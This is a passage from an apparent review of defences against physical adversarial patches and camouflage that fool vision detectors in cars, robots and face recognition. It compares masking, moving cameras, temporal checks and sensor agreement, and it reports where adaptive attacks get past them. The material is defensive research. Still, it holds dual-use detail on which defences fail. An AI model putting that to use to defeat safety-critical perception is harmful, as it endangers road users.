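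How well a defence works also depends on the size of the pattern. With patches of the usual size, feature clipping kept the detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When Zhang and colleagues made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it through the clipping, the defence no longer helped. Patches of the same size optimised without the clipping left average precision above 60%, so testing only those patches would have missed the weakness.

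In *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues deliberately left published vehicle textures unmodified. Using fixed patterns this way allows a fair comparison of the textures but can't establish how well a defence would hold up.

### Masking suspicious regions

Many filters assume that an adversarial pattern is busier than its surroundings. Some measure this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have value i. If 64 values are equally common, H is 6 bits. A camouflage pattern with four equally common colours has only 2 bits before shading and noise add to it, so it may pass as ordinary cloth.

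*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested masking on simulated cars in CARLA, each with a patch on its side. Its detection scores are average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A noisy-looking patch lowered the undefended detector's score from 81% to 28%. PatchZero, which uses a trained network to find patches and blank them out, raised it to 76%. Against a camouflage patch designed with AdvCaT, PatchZero raised the score only from 39% to 41%.

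Masking can also remove the object along with the pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' rendered images, SAC lowered average precision from 89% to 48% for people in harmless random textures. With the printed clothes, SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence, presumably because they found nothing to remove. Chen and colleagues report that their textures for misleading robots stayed effective under several common defences.

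### Moving the camera

Embodied active defence uses two networks. One combines each new view with a running summary of the earlier views and predicts what the object is. The other uses that summary to choose the next camera movement, ideally the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label, again measured as entropy. For example, if two labels are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A view that shifts the odds to 90:10 lowers it to 0.47 bits, so it is better than a view that shifts them to 70:30, which lowers it only to 0.88 bits.

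Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated faces with patches covering 8% of the image. When the camera moved at random and the system simply pooled the views, a patch optimised over many angles succeeded in 77% of impersonation attempts. Training a network to combine the views cut this to 31%, choosing the movements cut it to 11%, and training with random-noise patches cut it to 7%. When attackers optimised their patches over possible camera movements, 8% of impersonation attempts and 22% of attempts to avoid recognition succeeded against the full system.

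The method helped less in street scenes with patches on billboards. The patches lowered a detector's mean average precision from 46.6% to 30.6%, and active defence raised it to 39.4%, recovering just over half of the drop.

Yang and colleagues extended the approach from four views to 16 and trained it by trial and error, so it no longer needs a differentiable simulator. They tested it on scanned 3D objects with a patch painted into the texture. The table gives attack success rates, counting any wrong label as a success.

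| Defence | Patch designed without the defence | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| LGS | 65% | 93% |
| PatchZero | 8% | 81% |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 60% |
| SAC | 10% | 57% |
| Moving camera | 4% | 29% |

The moving camera did best in both columns, but the test favoured it. The patch filled 20% of the object's bounding box seen from the front, and the camera could swing 90 degrees to either side or look down from above, where much less of the patch was visible. An object with a pattern all over would have no clean side for the camera to find. The adaptive attack was also incomplete. The researchers tried optimising a patch through the whole sequence of views for the earlier four-view system, but they report no such result for the 16-view version.

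The moving camera also sometimes failed when a patch covered the most informative part of an object. The system kept classifying a green doll with a patch over its face as "broccoli". All of these tests took place in simulation, and many real cameras can't be moved freely to get other views. A security camera is often fixed to a wall, and a car can't circle an obstacle before braking.

### Consistency over time

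A moving car collects new views anyway, so its software can check whether successive frames agree. For example, it can accept a label only after seeing it in ten consecutive frames. An attack that works in most frames can still fail to fool this check, because a single frame in which it fails interrupts the run. Such a frame can also keep a tracker from dropping an object.

The best physical evidence for using memory as a defense comes from the commercial cars described earlier. Their memory for signs probably helped them resist printed patches, but the researchers could not switch it off to test this.

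A consistency check can't flag an object that the detector misses in every frame, because the detector's outputs all agree. *AdvSerial* optimises clothing to cause long gaps in detection. Memory can also prolong an error, as in Jia and colleagues' attack on a tracker. Wu and colleagues' result with random camera movement is another reason for caution, because a pattern optimised over many views can cause the same error from most of them.

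### Agreement between sensors

Paint barely affects the timing of laser pulses, so a laser scanner may still detect a car that an adversarial paint pattern hides from the camera. A system can treat that disagreement as a warning. If the pattern hides the car in 90% of camera frames, the scanner misses it in 5%, and the errors are independent, both sensors miss it in only 4.5%. However, a vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will have more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of frames, the vehicle will brake wrongly in about 2%.

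The calculation fails when one object fools both sensors, as the altered traffic cone did. The outfit in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* targets only thermal cameras and looks ordinary in visible light, so a normal camera should still detect the wearer and reveal a mismatch between the two results. Clothing that fooled both cameras would produce no such mismatch. The thermal outfit also works poorly at long distances or when something blocks much of the pattern.

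A system with several sensors doesn't necessarily compare their data. *RenderBender* describes an attack by Abdelfattah and colleagues (2021) on a cascaded driving system, in which the output of one stage feeds the next. If the camera stage comes first, an object that it misses may never reach the stage that uses the laser data. These studies attacked detectors, not a separate check for disagreement between sensors, so they are better evidence of how such a check could fail than of how often it would work.
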